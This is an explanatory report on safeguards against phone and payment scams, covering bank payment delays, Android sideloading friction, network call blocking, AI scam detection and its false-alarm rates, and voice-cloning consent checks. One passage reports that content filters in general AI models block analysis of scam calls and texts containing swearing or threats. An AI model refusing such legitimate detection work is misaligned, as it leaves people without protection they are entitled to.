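Scammers rush victims so that they don't stop to think, and stay in constant contact so that they don't ask anyone for advice. An enforced delay could weaken both tactics. Victims have less reason to panic when they can't speed up the payment, and if the scammer hangs up in the meantime, they can ring a relative. A delay could protect even people who know nothing about the technology, because they don't have to recognise a cloned voice, understand a warning or find a setting.

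The right length for a delay depends on what is supposed to happen during it. A frightened person may start to have doubts within an hour, but may not be able to reach a daughter at work until the evening. A bank may need days to question the customer and contact the receiving bank, but it can then stop a fraud even if the customer never has doubts.

Deborah Del Mastro's caller controlled her for five and a half hours, so a one-hour delay would have ended while he was still giving orders. An overnight delay might have outlasted his control. But a delay on bank transfers would have helped neither Del Mastro, who paid at shop counters, nor Sharon Brightwell, who paid in cash.

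### How banks make people wait

*Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds*, a discussion paper the Reserve Bank of India published in April 2026, describes the British and Singaporean rules and proposes a simpler one for India.

| | Britain | Singapore | India (April proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the delay | The bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud | A new device, reset credentials or a first transfer to a new recipient | Any transfer above ₹10,000 (about $110) to a person or small business |
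| Length | Up to 72 hours | At least 12 hours | One hour |
| Who can shorten or waive it | The bank | Nobody, since 12 hours is the minimum | The customer, for one payment or one recipient |
| Where the money is | In the customer's account | In the customer's account | Provisionally debited, but still at the customer's bank |

All three keep the money at the customer's own bank, so nobody has to recover it from a criminal's accounts. A British bank must tell the customer why it is holding the payment, and can use the time to contact the receiving bank or the police. In Singapore, the bank may limit outgoing payments during the wait instead of stopping them all. Some of Singapore's triggers mainly target thieves who take over an account, and may not catch a coached victim, who can pay from a phone they have used for years.

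Swedish banks agreed in 2024 to add cooling-off periods as well, but each bank designs its own.

The British rule depends on the bank noticing something suspicious, while India's lag would have needed no detection. The earlier invented example had a million payments, of which 1,000 were scams, and a detector that caught half the scams and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest payments. A one-hour lag on every payment would give all 1,000 victims an hour to reconsider and delay 999,000 honest payments, for 999,000 hours of delay. Holding only the flagged payments would give 500 victims up to three days and delay 9,990 honest payments, for at most about 719,000 hours. The total delay to honest payments is similar, but the second rule concentrates it on about 1% of them, and a three-day delay could make someone lose a house they were trying to buy.

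### How India chose 10,000 rupees

Digital payment fraud reported to India's national cybercrime portal grew from 260,000 cases in 2021 to 2.8 million in 2025, when it totaled about ₹229 billion ($2.5 billion). The Reserve Bank wanted to keep small everyday payments instant, so it looked for a threshold that would exempt many payments but little of the stolen money. Transactions above ₹10,000 made up about 45% of reported fraud cases and 98.5% of their value.

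Applying those shares to the 2025 totals gives a rough picture of what falls on each side of the line.

| Size of fraud | Cases | Total value | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above ₹10,000 | 1.26 million | ₹225.9 billion | ₹179,000 |
| ₹10,000 or less | 1.54 million | ₹3.4 billion | ₹2,200 |

The Reserve Bank reports that nearly 92% of the value lies above ₹50,000, so raising the threshold from ₹10,000 to that level would have reduced coverage by only about 6.5 percentage points. To choose between the two thresholds, a regulator also needs to know how many honest payments fall between them, since the higher one would exempt those payments from the delay.

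Counting by value also gives little weight to poorer people's losses. The threshold leaves out more than half the victims, and losing ₹2,200 may hurt a poor household more than losing ₹179,000 hurts a rich one. People with little money in the bank would therefore get the least protection from the lag, whatever their technical literacy.

Criminals would also adapt. The figures come from scams in which they had no reason to keep payments small, and the proposed limit applied to each transaction separately. A scammer could steal the same amount as the average large loss in 18 payments of just under ₹10,000 each. A limit on the daily total would make this harder, but it would delay more legitimate payments.

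### What India has decided since

India has not adopted the lag. The Reserve Bank published draft rules without it on 23 November 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). The public can comment until 14 December, and most of the rules would take effect in July 2027.

Among the drawbacks the Reserve Bank of India had listed in April were that banks would have to rebuild their systems, customers might not understand why some payments were slow, and a lag conflicts with the idea of instant payment. Vixio's *India Considers Measures to Fight Rising Digital Payments Fraud* (2026), a trade-press analysis, warned that an hour's wait could destroy the appeal of UPI, the instant system that handles 81% of India's retail digital payments. Vixio still expected the Reserve Bank to go ahead.

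The draft instead gives customers more controls. Mithun MK, in *RBI draft*, describes a one-tap "Stop Switch" that blocks all new payments the customer initiates. Customers could also set limits per payment, per recipient or per day, and turn off a payment channel entirely or for certain hours. The draft keeps an hour's wait only in a voluntary scheme, in which the bank cancels a large transfer unless a trusted person approves it within the hour.

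This replaces a default with tools that customers must find and use. The Stop Switch could help someone who suspects that a criminal has got into their account, but a victim who believes the caller has no reason to press it. Limits set in advance are more promising because a cautious customer or a helpful relative can choose them without pressure. The effectiveness of these controls depends largely on how quickly a customer can undo them. Turning a channel back on requires an identity check at least as strong as the one for turning it off, but a coached victim can pass it. The draft also lets banks add a cooling-off period, which would be a much better obstacle.

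India may still get something like the British hold. In a recent case about "digital arrests", the Supreme Court pushed for banks to suspend transfers that don't fit a customer's past behaviour, according to Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026). In a digital arrest, criminals posing as police keep the victim on a video call, sometimes for days, and demand money. Indians filed more than 21,900 complaints about these scams between January and August 2026, with losses of over ₹6.47 billion, or about ₹295,000 per complaint. A victim who has been on such a call for two days would probably still be on it after a one-hour lag.

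### A 30-second pause during a call

Phones can impose a delay before the customer reaches the bank's payment screen. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* describes a warning that appears when someone opens a participating banking or payment app while sharing their screen and talking to a number that isn't in their contacts. One tap ends the call and stops the screen sharing. Anyone who wants to continue has to wait 30 seconds.

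Google tested the feature in Britain in 2025, then extended it to most major British banks and started pilots in Brazil, India and the United States. It works on Android 11 and later, and the user doesn't have to switch it on.

The trigger is well chosen. Few people have an honest reason to show their bank account to a stranger on the phone, so false alarms should be rare and users should be slow to start ignoring the warning. But the trigger is narrow. A fake distress call doesn't require screen sharing. The warning also wouldn't appear if the scammer called the landline, and it might not appear if they faked the number of someone in the victim's contacts.

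Half a minute is also a very short time to calm down, and the scammer can keep talking throughout. Any benefit probably comes mostly from the one-tap option to end the call, which resembles the exit buttons that worked in the British banking experiment. Google reports that the pilot helped "thousands" of British users end calls that could have cost them money. But it doesn't compare them with similar users who saw no pause, and some of those who hung up may not have been talking to a scammer or may have answered when the phone rang again.

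### A day's wait to install an app

Google's longer delay applies to sideloading, or installing an app from outside a phone's official store. Scammers persuade people to sideload malicious apps that can, for example, read security codes sent by the bank. Google is now requiring developers to register their identity, and people who want an app from an unregistered developer must first go through an "advanced flow".

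Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, explains the purpose of each step. The last column of the table adds the scammer's most obvious response.

| Step | Google's reason | Obvious response |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on developer mode in the settings | Prevents accidental or one-tap changes | Read the instructions aloud |
| Confirm that nobody is coaching you | Catches victims who are being talked through it | Tell the victim to deny it |
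| Restart the phone and unlock it | Cuts off calls and remote access | Ring back, or use another phone |
| Wait one day | Removes urgency and gives time to think | Call again tomorrow |
| Confirm with a fingerprint, face or PIN | Shows that the owner is making the change | Ask the victim to do it |

The first two steps probably do little against a competent scammer. The question about coaching, like a bank's question about the purpose of a payment, depends on the victim answering honestly. The restart is better because it doesn't depend on honesty. The victim is alone for a minute or so, and when the phone comes back on, they could ring someone else before the scammer rings them. Then the scammer has to keep the victim convinced overnight, while the victim sleeps, sees family or mentions the strange call to a neighbour.

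The user goes through the procedure only once. They can then allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely, and any later app brings up only a warning with an "Install anyway" button. If a grandson goes through the procedure on his grandmother's phone to install a game and allows such apps indefinitely, she has no waiting period when a scammer calls a year later.

A criminal can also avoid the procedure by registering as a developer, perhaps under somebody else's name. Sameer Samat, who heads Google's Android business, acknowledged in an interview quoted in Android Authority's *Android's new sideloading rules are here* (2026) that registration identifies an app's developer but does not make the app safe. The day's wait also does not prevent scams that use an ordinary screen-sharing app from the official store.

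### The rollout and the dispute over openness

Google scheduled the advanced flow for August 2026. The registration requirement took effect on 30 September in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and Google later reported that the launch had succeeded. According to Google's *Android developer verification* (2026), the requirement began with seven app stores, including those of Google, Samsung and Xiaomi. Google plans to extend it worldwide to all apps on certified Android devices in 2027.

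The timetable leaves some doubt about how much protection people have now. It limits the first phase to installations from the seven stores, but a scammer would normally send a link. However, under the same timetable, unregistered apps require either the advanced flow or adb, a developers' tool that installs apps from a computer. If phones do not yet check apps installed from links, the delay will not stop the scam it was designed for until the wider launch.

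Critics of the rules worry that Android is becoming less open. Phones that ship with Google's services make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to a count by F-Droid, an independent store for open-source apps, cited in The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026). Google would therefore set conditions for nearly every developer in that market, including those who have never used its store. Ordinary registration can require a government-issued identity document and a fee, which some volunteer developers will be unwilling to provide. Their users would have to use the advanced flow, and some would surely give up during the day-long wait.

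Google replies that people who want to take informed risks still can. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 20 devices without providing an identity document or paying a fee, and developers can still use adb. Samat argues that a platform used by billions of people has to be safe as well as open. Google considers warnings alone too weak because people under pressure ignore them.

The dispute over the wait seems easier to settle than the one over registration, because an expert waits one day only once per phone, whereas India's delay would have applied repeatedly to large transfers. The problem lasts longer for a developer who refuses to register, because the wait discourages each new user.

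Google told Android Authority that it had worked with power users to find a delay that was annoying but not a deal-breaker. This is a sensible way to learn how long a delay experts will tolerate, but it does not show how long a frightened person needs to escape a scammer's influence, and this safeguard has to be designed around that person.

### Coaching people past the delay

If customers can waive a delay, a scammer can talk them into waiving it. The Reserve Bank of India proposed a delay that let customers exempt an urgent payment or put a recipient on a list of approved payees, but it warned that fraudsters might persuade victims to use the exemption.

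The exemption could easily help the wrong people. A customer with low technical literacy may never discover it when paying a builder, and so wait an hour every time, but will find it easily when a scammer on the phone explains which buttons to press.

Suppose a one-hour delay would lead 30% of victims to cancel. If scammers can get 60% of victims to waive the delay, and the rest cancel at the same 30% rate, only 12% of all victims would cancel (0.4 × 0.3). A longer warning on the exemption screen would probably change little, because the scammer can talk over that too.

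A better solution is to delay the exemption itself. If adding someone to the approved list took effect only the next day, customers could still prepare for a planned payment, but a victim could not remove the payment delay during the scammer's call. The Reserve Bank had already proposed a similar 24-hour wait elsewhere in its April paper, for customers changing their trusted person. However, a genuine emergency payment to a new recipient would be late, so banks would need another way to release it, such as a conversation with trained staff.

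A hold that only the bank can lift avoids the waiver problem, but scammers can use it to support their story. A customer who believes that corrupt bank employees are stealing their savings may take the hold as proof. The bank's explanation therefore matters, and so does how the bank delivers it, because a customer who has spent the morning talking to a fake bank investigator can't easily tell which caller is real.

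### Scams that last for months

Urgency matters much less in romance and investment scams. The victim may have talked to the scammer every day for months and discussed the investment with friends. Most of the cryptocurrency investment victims the FBI contacted did not know they were being scammed, and a 72-hour delay would be unlikely to change their minds.

Rules that focus on new recipients are especially poorly suited to these scams. They delay the first transfer, which may be a small test payment, but not later ones, because the recipient is no longer new. Under India's proposal, an investor who had put a fake trading company on the approved list could have sent it their life savings with no delay.

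A delay can still help if someone uses it to investigate or talk to the customer, but a bank achieves very little if it simply waits three days and then releases the money. During the hold, the bank can look into the receiving account, police can visit, or an employee can ask how the customer met this adviser and whether they have ever managed to withdraw any money. Persuading a person who is in love with the scammer may take several conversations.

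### What researchers have measured

The best available evidence comes from US state laws that allow long holds. In 2016, states began letting brokers and investment advisers delay a suspicious withdrawal by an older client, typically for 15 to 25 days, with a possible extension of 10 more. The laws also let them discuss their concerns with a trusted contact, which privacy rules had made difficult. The laws did not require either step.

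Carlin, Umar and Yi (2022), in *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, took advantage of the fact that 30 states adopted such laws at different times. In its simplest form, their method is:

effect = change in states with the new law − change over the same period in states without it

The subtraction removes national trends, such as a general rise in fraud. It gives the right answer only if both groups of states would have had the same trend without the law. The researchers found that earlier levels of abuse did not predict when a state adopted the law.

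Monthly reports of elder financial abuse fell by 3% of a standard deviation in the first year and 7% by the second. A standard deviation measures how much the monthly counts typically vary, so if it were 10 reports, the second-year effect would be 0.7 fewer reports a month in each county. The effect is small, but the laws covered only money that these professionals handled. Police data also showed a drop in financial crimes against older people, particularly crimes involving larger losses, which makes it less likely that professionals had merely become slower to file reports.

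We cannot tell from these results what the delay achieved by itself. The head of Alabama's securities division told the researchers that professionals there handled nine out of ten cases by reaching a trusted contact, and stopped a payment only as a last resort. Tarik Umar, one of the researchers, told Rice Business that the most effective intervention is sometimes "just a minor delay" or a call to a trusted contact, but the study supports the two in combination.

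The crimes also differ from a distress-call scam. In a sample of elder exploitation cases that Carlin and colleagues cite, 51% involved strangers, 36% family members and 25% caregivers, with some overlap. A nephew may decide not to steal from his aunt if he learns that her adviser can now block withdrawals, but a criminal abroad may never hear of the law. The effect was stronger where older people were more socially isolated, as the theory would predict, but the researchers measured isolation by area, using Facebook connections and the number of religious congregations. They did not measure technical literacy, and people with an investment adviser are hardly typical of people who struggle to use a phone.

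Banks also have to be willing to use a hold. About half of US states let banks delay transactions when they suspect that someone is exploiting an older or vulnerable customer, and many of these laws protect a bank from liability if it acts in good faith. The ABA Foundation, the charitable arm of the American banking industry's trade association, commissioned a survey of 158 banks about the laws. Among respondents in states with such a law, 54.5% had used it for its intended purpose, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA Foundation releases report on state hold laws* (2025).

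## What can phones and networks block without asking the user?

Telephone networks and phone makers can act earlier than a bank, which can hold a payment only after a scammer has persuaded someone to make it. They can block the scammer's call, interrupt it or lock the settings the scammer wants the victim to change. Some of these protections work automatically, but users have to find others in a menu and turn them on.

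| Protection | On by default | Where it works | Landlines and old handsets | What the user must still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network blocking of faked numbers | Yes | Britain; other countries have their own rules | Yes | Nothing |
| Caller signatures | Yes | US networks that use internet technology | Partly | Judge the caller |
| Check on a contact's phone | Yes | Android 12 and later, if both people use Google's phone app | No | Heed a warning |
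| Check with a bank's app | Yes | Android 11 and later, participating banks | No | Install the app and sign in |
| iPhone call screening | No | iPhone 11 and later with iOS 26, in nine languages | No | Turn it on and judge the caller's reason |
| AI analysis of calls | No | Recent Pixels in 13 countries, Samsung Galaxy S26 in the US | No | Turn it on and heed a warning |
| AI analysis of texts | Yes | Google Messages in more than 20 countries | No | Heed a warning |
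| Settings locked during calls | Yes | Android 16; one lock from Android 6 | No | Nothing |
| Contact-only phone | Once someone sets it up | Special mobiles and some landline phones | Yes, with a new handset | Have someone keep the list up to date |

### Stopping calls in the network

Phone networks can protect someone using even a 40-year-old landline handset, because they can act on a call before the phone rings. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, explains in *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026) that every call carries two numbers. The Network Number shows phone companies where the call came from, and the Presentation Number is the one the recipient sees. The two can differ for good reasons, such as when a call centre rings on a bank's behalf, but scammers also use this to display a false number.

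Ofcom expects phone companies to block most calls from abroad that display a British landline number. Phone companies also block calls from numbers that banks and public bodies use only for receiving calls. BT stopped a million calls a day in its first month of blocking faked landline numbers, according to Morgan's guide for the consumer group Which?, *How to screen calls on your iPhone, Android phone and landline*.

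The large companies now block about 1% of all calls, though that figure doesn't show how many of the blocked calls were scams. Many suspicious calls still get through, and in February 2026, 39% of landline users and 32% of mobile users told Ofcom they had received one in the past three months. The survey used an online panel, so it missed people who have a landline but no internet.

Calls from abroad that show a British mobile number are still hard to block, because networks often can't tell a scammer from a customer on holiday. Ofcom decided against blocking them, since that could cut off genuine travellers. Instead, from 15 July 2027, it expects networks to show the number as "withheld" unless they can verify the call. In Ofcom's survey, 24% of people said they were likely to answer an unknown British mobile number and 17% a withheld one, so the change may only modestly reduce how many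 people answer strangers. It should help more when a scammer fakes a relative's number, since the relative's name will no longer appear.

A real call from a daughter abroad will also show up as "withheld" if she is on an older foreign network. Ofcom planned to make networks restore the genuine number in such cases, but dropped the idea because it judged the cost too high for the benefit. Parents whose children are travelling therefore can't safely ignore all withheld calls.

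American phone networks use a system of digital signatures called STIR/SHAKEN. The company that puts a call onto the network signs it and grades what it knows about the caller. An A means it knows the customer and knows that the customer has the right to use the number, a B means it knows only the customer, and a C means it knows neither. The receiving company checks the signature and can use the grade when deciding whether to block or label the call. The system works only on networks that use internet technology, according to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from the US communications regulator to tighten the rules. Older networks are still exempt, as the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025) confirms.

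A single old network along the route can remove a call's signature. Only 47.5% of calls arrived signed in August 2026, and 33.8% had an A grade, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). The largest carriers signed 85% of the traffic they exchanged in 2025, compared with 17.5% for smaller carriers, according to the GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026). People with landlines from small rural companies may therefore benefit least. Even an A grade confirms only the caller's number, and scammers can rent real numbers.

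### Checking a familiar number

In June 2026, Google began introducing a check for scammers who fake the number of someone in the victim's contacts. *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) describes it as a digital handshake. When a daughter calls her mother, the daughter's phone also sends a hidden confirmation. If a call shows the daughter's number but no confirmation arrives, the mother's phone contacts the daughter's. If the daughter's phone isn't making a call, the mother sees a warning to hang up.

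Google's fake call detection doesn't analyze the voice, so the quality of a voice clone doesn't affect it. But both people on the call need Google's phone, contacts and messaging apps. The rollout began with Google's Pixel phones, and Samsung phones will get the feature later, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Google rolls out fake call detection on Android phones* (2026). As a hypothetical example, if half the population had suitable phones and relatives chose their phones independently, the feature would cover only a quarter of pairs of relatives (0.5 × 0.5).

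A warning might have helped Sharon Brightwell if the call really showed her daughter's number, but she would have had to trust the warning over the sobbing she heard.

A similar check for banks goes further and ends calls that falsely appear to come from a participating bank. The phone checks with the bank's app whether the bank is really calling. Google's *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) names Revolut, Itaú and Nubank as the first participating banks. The customer must have the bank's app and have signed in to it, so the check doesn't protect someone who banks at a branch because apps confuse them.

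Google's two descriptions of the check differ. According to the announcement, the phone hangs up if the app confirms that the bank is not calling. According to Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls*, it hangs up if the bank can't confirm that the call is genuine. Under the second rule, a fault in the bank's systems could cut off a call from a real fraud investigator.

### Asking strangers why they are calling

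iPhone owners can choose in the settings to screen calls from unsaved numbers, which makes callers state their reason before the phone rings, or to send all such calls straight to voicemail, according to Apple's *Manage unknown callers on iPhone*. Sentinel Colorado reports that screening requires an iPhone 11 or later running iOS 26. An Apple engineer lists the nine supported languages in a developers' forum thread, *Will the call screening feature be available in all iOS 26 capable iPhones?*. Google's Pixel phones have a similar tool, but most other Android phones only flag or silence suspected spam, as Morgan explains.

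Scammers hang up when call screening asks them to identify themselves, according to Tom's Guide's *I haven't answered a scam call in months*. That is probably true of scammers who dial thousands of numbers looking for easy targets. But a scammer posing as a relative in trouble has a reason ready, and "Mum, I've had an accident" would make most parents answer faster. A call that shows a contact's number isn't screened.

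### Locking settings during a call

Technical-support scammers often need the victim to weaken the phone's defences first. According to *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025* (Kleidermacher, 2025), Android now blocks some changes during a call with anyone outside the user's contacts. During these calls, users on Android 6 and later can't turn off Play Protect, Google's scanner for harmful apps. On Android 16, they also can't sideload an app for the first time or grant accessibility permission, which lets an app read and operate the screen.

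Disabled people rely on that permission, but tools turned on before the call keep working, according to Android Authority's *These new Android tools could stop scammers from robbing your loved ones* (2025), so a blind user's screen reader doesn't go silent during a call. The locks also exempt contacts, so a grandson can still talk his grandmother through a setting.

These locks apply whether or not the caller is honest. A genuine technician can ask the customer to make the change after the call, so an unnecessary lock delays the work by a few minutes. A scammer can get round the locks much as with Android's delays, by ringing back later or using the landline. The locks also don't affect a distress call, which requires no change to the phone.

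Android has another protection for victims who have already installed a malicious app. It hides one-time security codes from most apps for three hours, by which time a code is normally useless.

### Analysing the conversation

Google's Scam Detection analyses a call as it happens and alerts the user with sound and vibration if the conversation resembles a scam. The user can then end the call or dismiss the alert. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, the feature is off until the user turns it on in the phone app's settings. Google lists it as available on the Pixel 6 and later in the US, and on the Pixel 9 and later in 12 other countries. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* also lists Samsung's Galaxy S26 in the US.

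The same announcement describes an IT professional who hung up on a fake bank call after getting an alert. He admitted the call had convinced him even though he knew how such scams work. His story shows that technical people need this protection too, but he is also the kind of person who would find the setting.

Independent tests of Google's Scam Detection feature are few and small. For Android Authority's *I easily scammed Google's new Scam Detection feature*, a reporter tried a test version in late 2024. A colleague posing as a bank employee asked for gift cards and a wire transfer, and the reporter read out his Social Security number, but no alert appeared. Google's own script triggered an alert in one of two attempts. Techlicious couldn't trigger one with fake technical-support calls. Jetstream got a "Likely scam" alert in Japan around January 2026. None of these tests measured false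 alarms, and a colleague playing a scammer may not sound much like one.

Published error rates for other detectors depend heavily on the test. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (Vo, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that gives its first score after ten seconds of sound and updates it every two seconds. It classified about 97% of 320 artificial English calls correctly. But half of those calls were scams, and a model given only each call's length ranked a scam above an honest call 86% of the time. The artificial scams were therefore easy to detect in ways that real ones may not be. On a Mandarin test set, the detector's accuracy fell to 71%, where answering "scam" every time would have scored 53%.

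Content filters can also stop general AI models from analyzing scams. *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026) tested such models on 100 Turkish calls. They did worse with recordings than with transcripts, mainly because their filters blocked swearing, threats and police impersonation, all of which real scammers use. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of scam texts, likewise found that adding foul language could stop commercial models from judging whether a message was a scam. It also tested a model built to detect fraud, which wrongly flagged 60.2% of legitimate messages.

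### Ten false alarms for every scam

As with payments, even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when scams are rare. Suppose one call in a thousand is a scam, and a detector catches 95% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of honest calls. These are invented numbers. In 100,000 calls, it would catch 95 of the 100 scams and flag 999 of the 99,900 honest calls. That is about ten false alarms for every scam caught, so an alert would be right less than 9% of the time. In general:

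false alarms per scam caught = (share of honest calls × share of them flagged) ÷ (share of scams × share of them caught)

The next table keeps the 95% catch rate and changes the other numbers. It includes two false-alarm rates from Kim and colleagues, who found that commercial AI models wrongly flagged 24% of honest cases on average and a model trained for the task wrongly flagged 2%.

| Calls analysed | Scams among them | Honest calls flagged | False alarms per scam caught |
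|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 24% | 252 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 21 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10.5 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.05 |
| Unknown numbers only | 1 in 20 | 1% | 0.2 |

The last row shows why it makes sense for Google to leave out calls from contacts. Analysing only riskier calls improves the ratio fifty-fold with the same detector. But a scam call that fakes a contact's number, such as a daughter's, would not be analysed.

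With the 1% detector, someone who receives five calls a day would get a false alarm about every three weeks and a scam call about twice a year. Many people would get used to dismissing the alerts, and would dismiss the one about the fake bank too. Google told Android Authority that it prefers to alert users only when there is little doubt, because each false alarm damages trust. That is a good reason to make a detector cautious, but it also means that users can't assume a call is safe when no alert appears.

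False alarms cause a different kind of harm for people who obey every warning. A user who can't tell why her phone flagged a call may hang up on her own clinic, and she has no way of learning that the alert was wrong.

Blocking needs higher accuracy than warning because the person being called can't correct a mistake. Suppose that stopping a scam call saves £200 on average, since most people who receive one lose nothing, and that blocking a legitimate call does £20 of harm. Per thousand calls, the 1% detector would save £190 by blocking and do about £200 of harm. Suppose instead that it only warned people, 40% of them heeded the warning, and each false alarm did £1 of harm. It would then save £76 and do £10 of harm, so the same detector would be worth using for warnings but not for blocking. Vo and colleagues also advise against using their detector to block calls automatically.

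Networks can safely block some calls because those calls are certain to be fake. For example, if a bank never makes calls from a particular number, every call that displays that number is fake.

### The privacy of a phone call

Software that detects scams from what callers say must also process the words of honest callers. Droid Life's *Pixel Phones Get New Scam Detection in Their Phone App* acknowledges that this "sounds super sketchy". Google says the phone does all the processing itself and doesn't store the audio or a transcript or send either to Google. The phone beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes to let both people know that scam detection is on.

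This largely addresses people's fear that a company is collecting their calls, provided they trust Google to keep to the arrangement. It doesn't solve the problem of consent, because a caller who dislikes the beep can only hang up, and one who doesn't recognise it may think the line is faulty.

Google leaves call analysis off by default because phone conversations are more fleeting than texts, which phones store anyway, according to *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*. That argument is not very strong, because a call is just as fleeting if the phone discards the audio. The other person's consent is a better reason to leave the feature off. The default still excludes most of the people who never open their settings. Google could reduce this problem by asking one plain question during the setup of a new phone, when a relative or shop assistant is often there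 to help.

Privacy also affects which phones can have the protection. Processing on the device requires a recent and usually expensive phone. To analyse landline calls, a phone company would have to process them in its network, which is what people who object to listening software fear. Vo and colleagues ran their detector on servers and have not shown that it works on a phone. They call for consent, secure storage and limits on how long anyone keeps the audio. *One Size Fits All?* (2025) proposes, as a compromise, a tool that removes sensitive details and lets users choose how much privacy they want, but software would still have to process the original words first.

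### Phones that accept only approved callers

A contact-only phone avoids both false alarms from AI and the privacy problem, because it rejects every stranger without analysing anything. The RAZ Memory Cell Phone, a US mobile for people with cognitive or memory problems, shows large photos of up to six trusted contacts in place of apps and menus. Verizon, which sells the phone, says in *Phone scams targeting older Americans are getting harder to spot* that a caregiver manages the contact list through a remote app and can block calls and texts from everyone else. Which? has tested cordless landline phones that can also reject everyone except chosen contacts.

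Rejecting all calls from unknown numbers suits someone with dementia who has a reliable caregiver. It is much less suitable for a healthy person who dislikes technology but needs to take calls from new numbers, such as a plumber's. If one in 20 calls from unknown numbers were a scam, as in the invented example, the phone would reject 19 legitimate calls for each scam. If the phone checks only the displayed number, a scammer who fakes a contact's number will still get through.

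The most serious risk is a missed call from a hospital. Doctors' offices often call from different numbers, as Tom's Guide notes, so Apple's advice to save the doctor's number helps only when the office calls from that number. Ofcom's *New rules to thwart text message scammers* warns that important calls can also come from withheld numbers. An iPhone does stop screening for 24 hours after its owner calls the emergency services, and US phone companies must make all reasonable efforts not to block calls from emergency centres.

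No such exception covers a daughter who breaks her phone in a car crash and calls from a stranger's. Her call would sound just like a distress scam, with an unknown number, a crying voice and a story about a missing phone. A phone that accepts calls only from contacts would block both her and a scammer, and a screening question would probably let both through. A safer design would send blocked callers to a voicemail that a second relative also receives. The daughter could then say which hospital she was in, and the family could call its switchboard.

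## What should AI developers build into their own products?

Phone companies can block a scam call only once a criminal has made it. AI developers can act earlier, while the criminal is still cloning the voice or writing the message. A safeguard at that stage requires nothing from the victim, so it protects a person with dementia just as well as a programmer. But scammers can avoid any company whose checks get in their way.

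### Proving that a speaker agreed

A scammer can often find a recording of a daughter's voice online, but not one of her agreeing to let someone clone it. Consent checks rely on that difference. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), from a company that hosts AI models for anyone to download, includes a working example:

1. Software writes two new sentences, one giving consent to a named cloning model and one about something ordinary, such as the weather.
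2. The speaker reads both aloud, preferably into a live microphone, because an uploaded file could be an edited recording.
3. Speech recognition compares the spoken words with the text.
4. If they match, the model clones the voice from that same recording.

A scammer can't use a video from social media, because no older recording contains the new sentences. If he reads the sentences aloud himself, he gets a clone of his own voice, because the clone is made from the consent recording. A service that clones from other files would also have to check that the speaker in those files is the same person as in the consent recording.

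Hugging Face concedes that someone could fake the consent sentence with a different cloning tool. A single service that doesn't check for consent can therefore weaken the check at every service that does.

Most honest users could pass such a check in a minute or so. People who have lost their speech to an illness could not, because they need software to rebuild their voice from old recordings. They would need another route, such as a review by the company's staff, and scammers would try that route too.

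### What voice-cloning companies do

In March 2025, the US product-testing organisation Consumer Reports compared six voice-cloning services in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* and found that four did not take basic steps to stop people from cloning a voice without permission. The table uses the company-by-company results that NBC Miami reported.

| Company | Check on consent in 2025 | Weakness |
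|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | A box to tick | Anyone can tick it |
| Resemble AI | A live recording | Consumer Reports played it a recording from a computer |
| Descript | A spoken consent statement | Another cloning service could fake it |

A tick box may help the company in court, but it does not stop anyone who is willing to lie. Most of the six companies also did little to learn who their customers were, as Senator Maggie Hassan noted in letters to voice-cloning companies (US Congress Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

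Speechify appears to have added a script for the speaker to read. In July 2026, however, the Consumer Federation of America complained to the FTC and state attorneys general that the service does not check whether the user has read it. *Draft Complaint* (2026) also alleges that Speechify does not filter the text its voices speak. The group's testers had it read out several known scam scripts, including a plea from a grandchild who needs bail. These are an advocacy group's allegations, not a regulator's findings. If they are true, Speechify's script does not work as a consent check.

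ElevenLabs lists more safeguards in *Safety*. It says it vets customers when they sign up, uses software and human reviewers to look for misuse, bans serious or persistent offenders and refers crimes to the police. It requires "technological verification" for its Professional Voice Cloning tool but lists no such check for its instant clones, the kind that fooled most listeners in the experiment with 220 cloned voices.

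Hassan asked the companies how many people they had caught cloning a voice without consent, and how many of those they caught only after the clone was made. The answers would show whether the safeguards work. ElevenLabs responded that it had "a comprehensive set of safeguards", while LOVO, Speechify and a fourth company, VEED, did not immediately respond, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026).

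### Blocking voices, words and anonymous clips

ElevenLabs also blocks clones of celebrities and other "high risk" voices. This may prevent some fake investment pitches like the one that deceived Steve Beauchamp, but it doesn't prevent distress calls that imitate private citizens, such as Sharon Brightwell's daughter. A company could let private citizens add their voices to the blocked list, but they would have to know the list existed and give a voice sample to every company that kept one. The people with the least technical literacy would therefore probably be the last to join.

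Developers could also check the words a user wants spoken. Hassan asked whether ElevenLabs flags phrases that scammers commonly use. A filter for those phrases would also stop a novelist from recording a kidnapping scene. Some newer tools convert a criminal's speech into another person's voice during the call, so there is no typed script to check, and the service would have to transcribe the conversation as it happened.

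Tracing a clip to its source mostly helps after the fraud. ElevenLabs has a public tool that estimates whether a clip came from its service, and it supports C2PA, a standard for attaching a record of origin to a media file. A journalist with a suspicious file can use both, but Brightwell heard the voice on a phone call and had no file to check.

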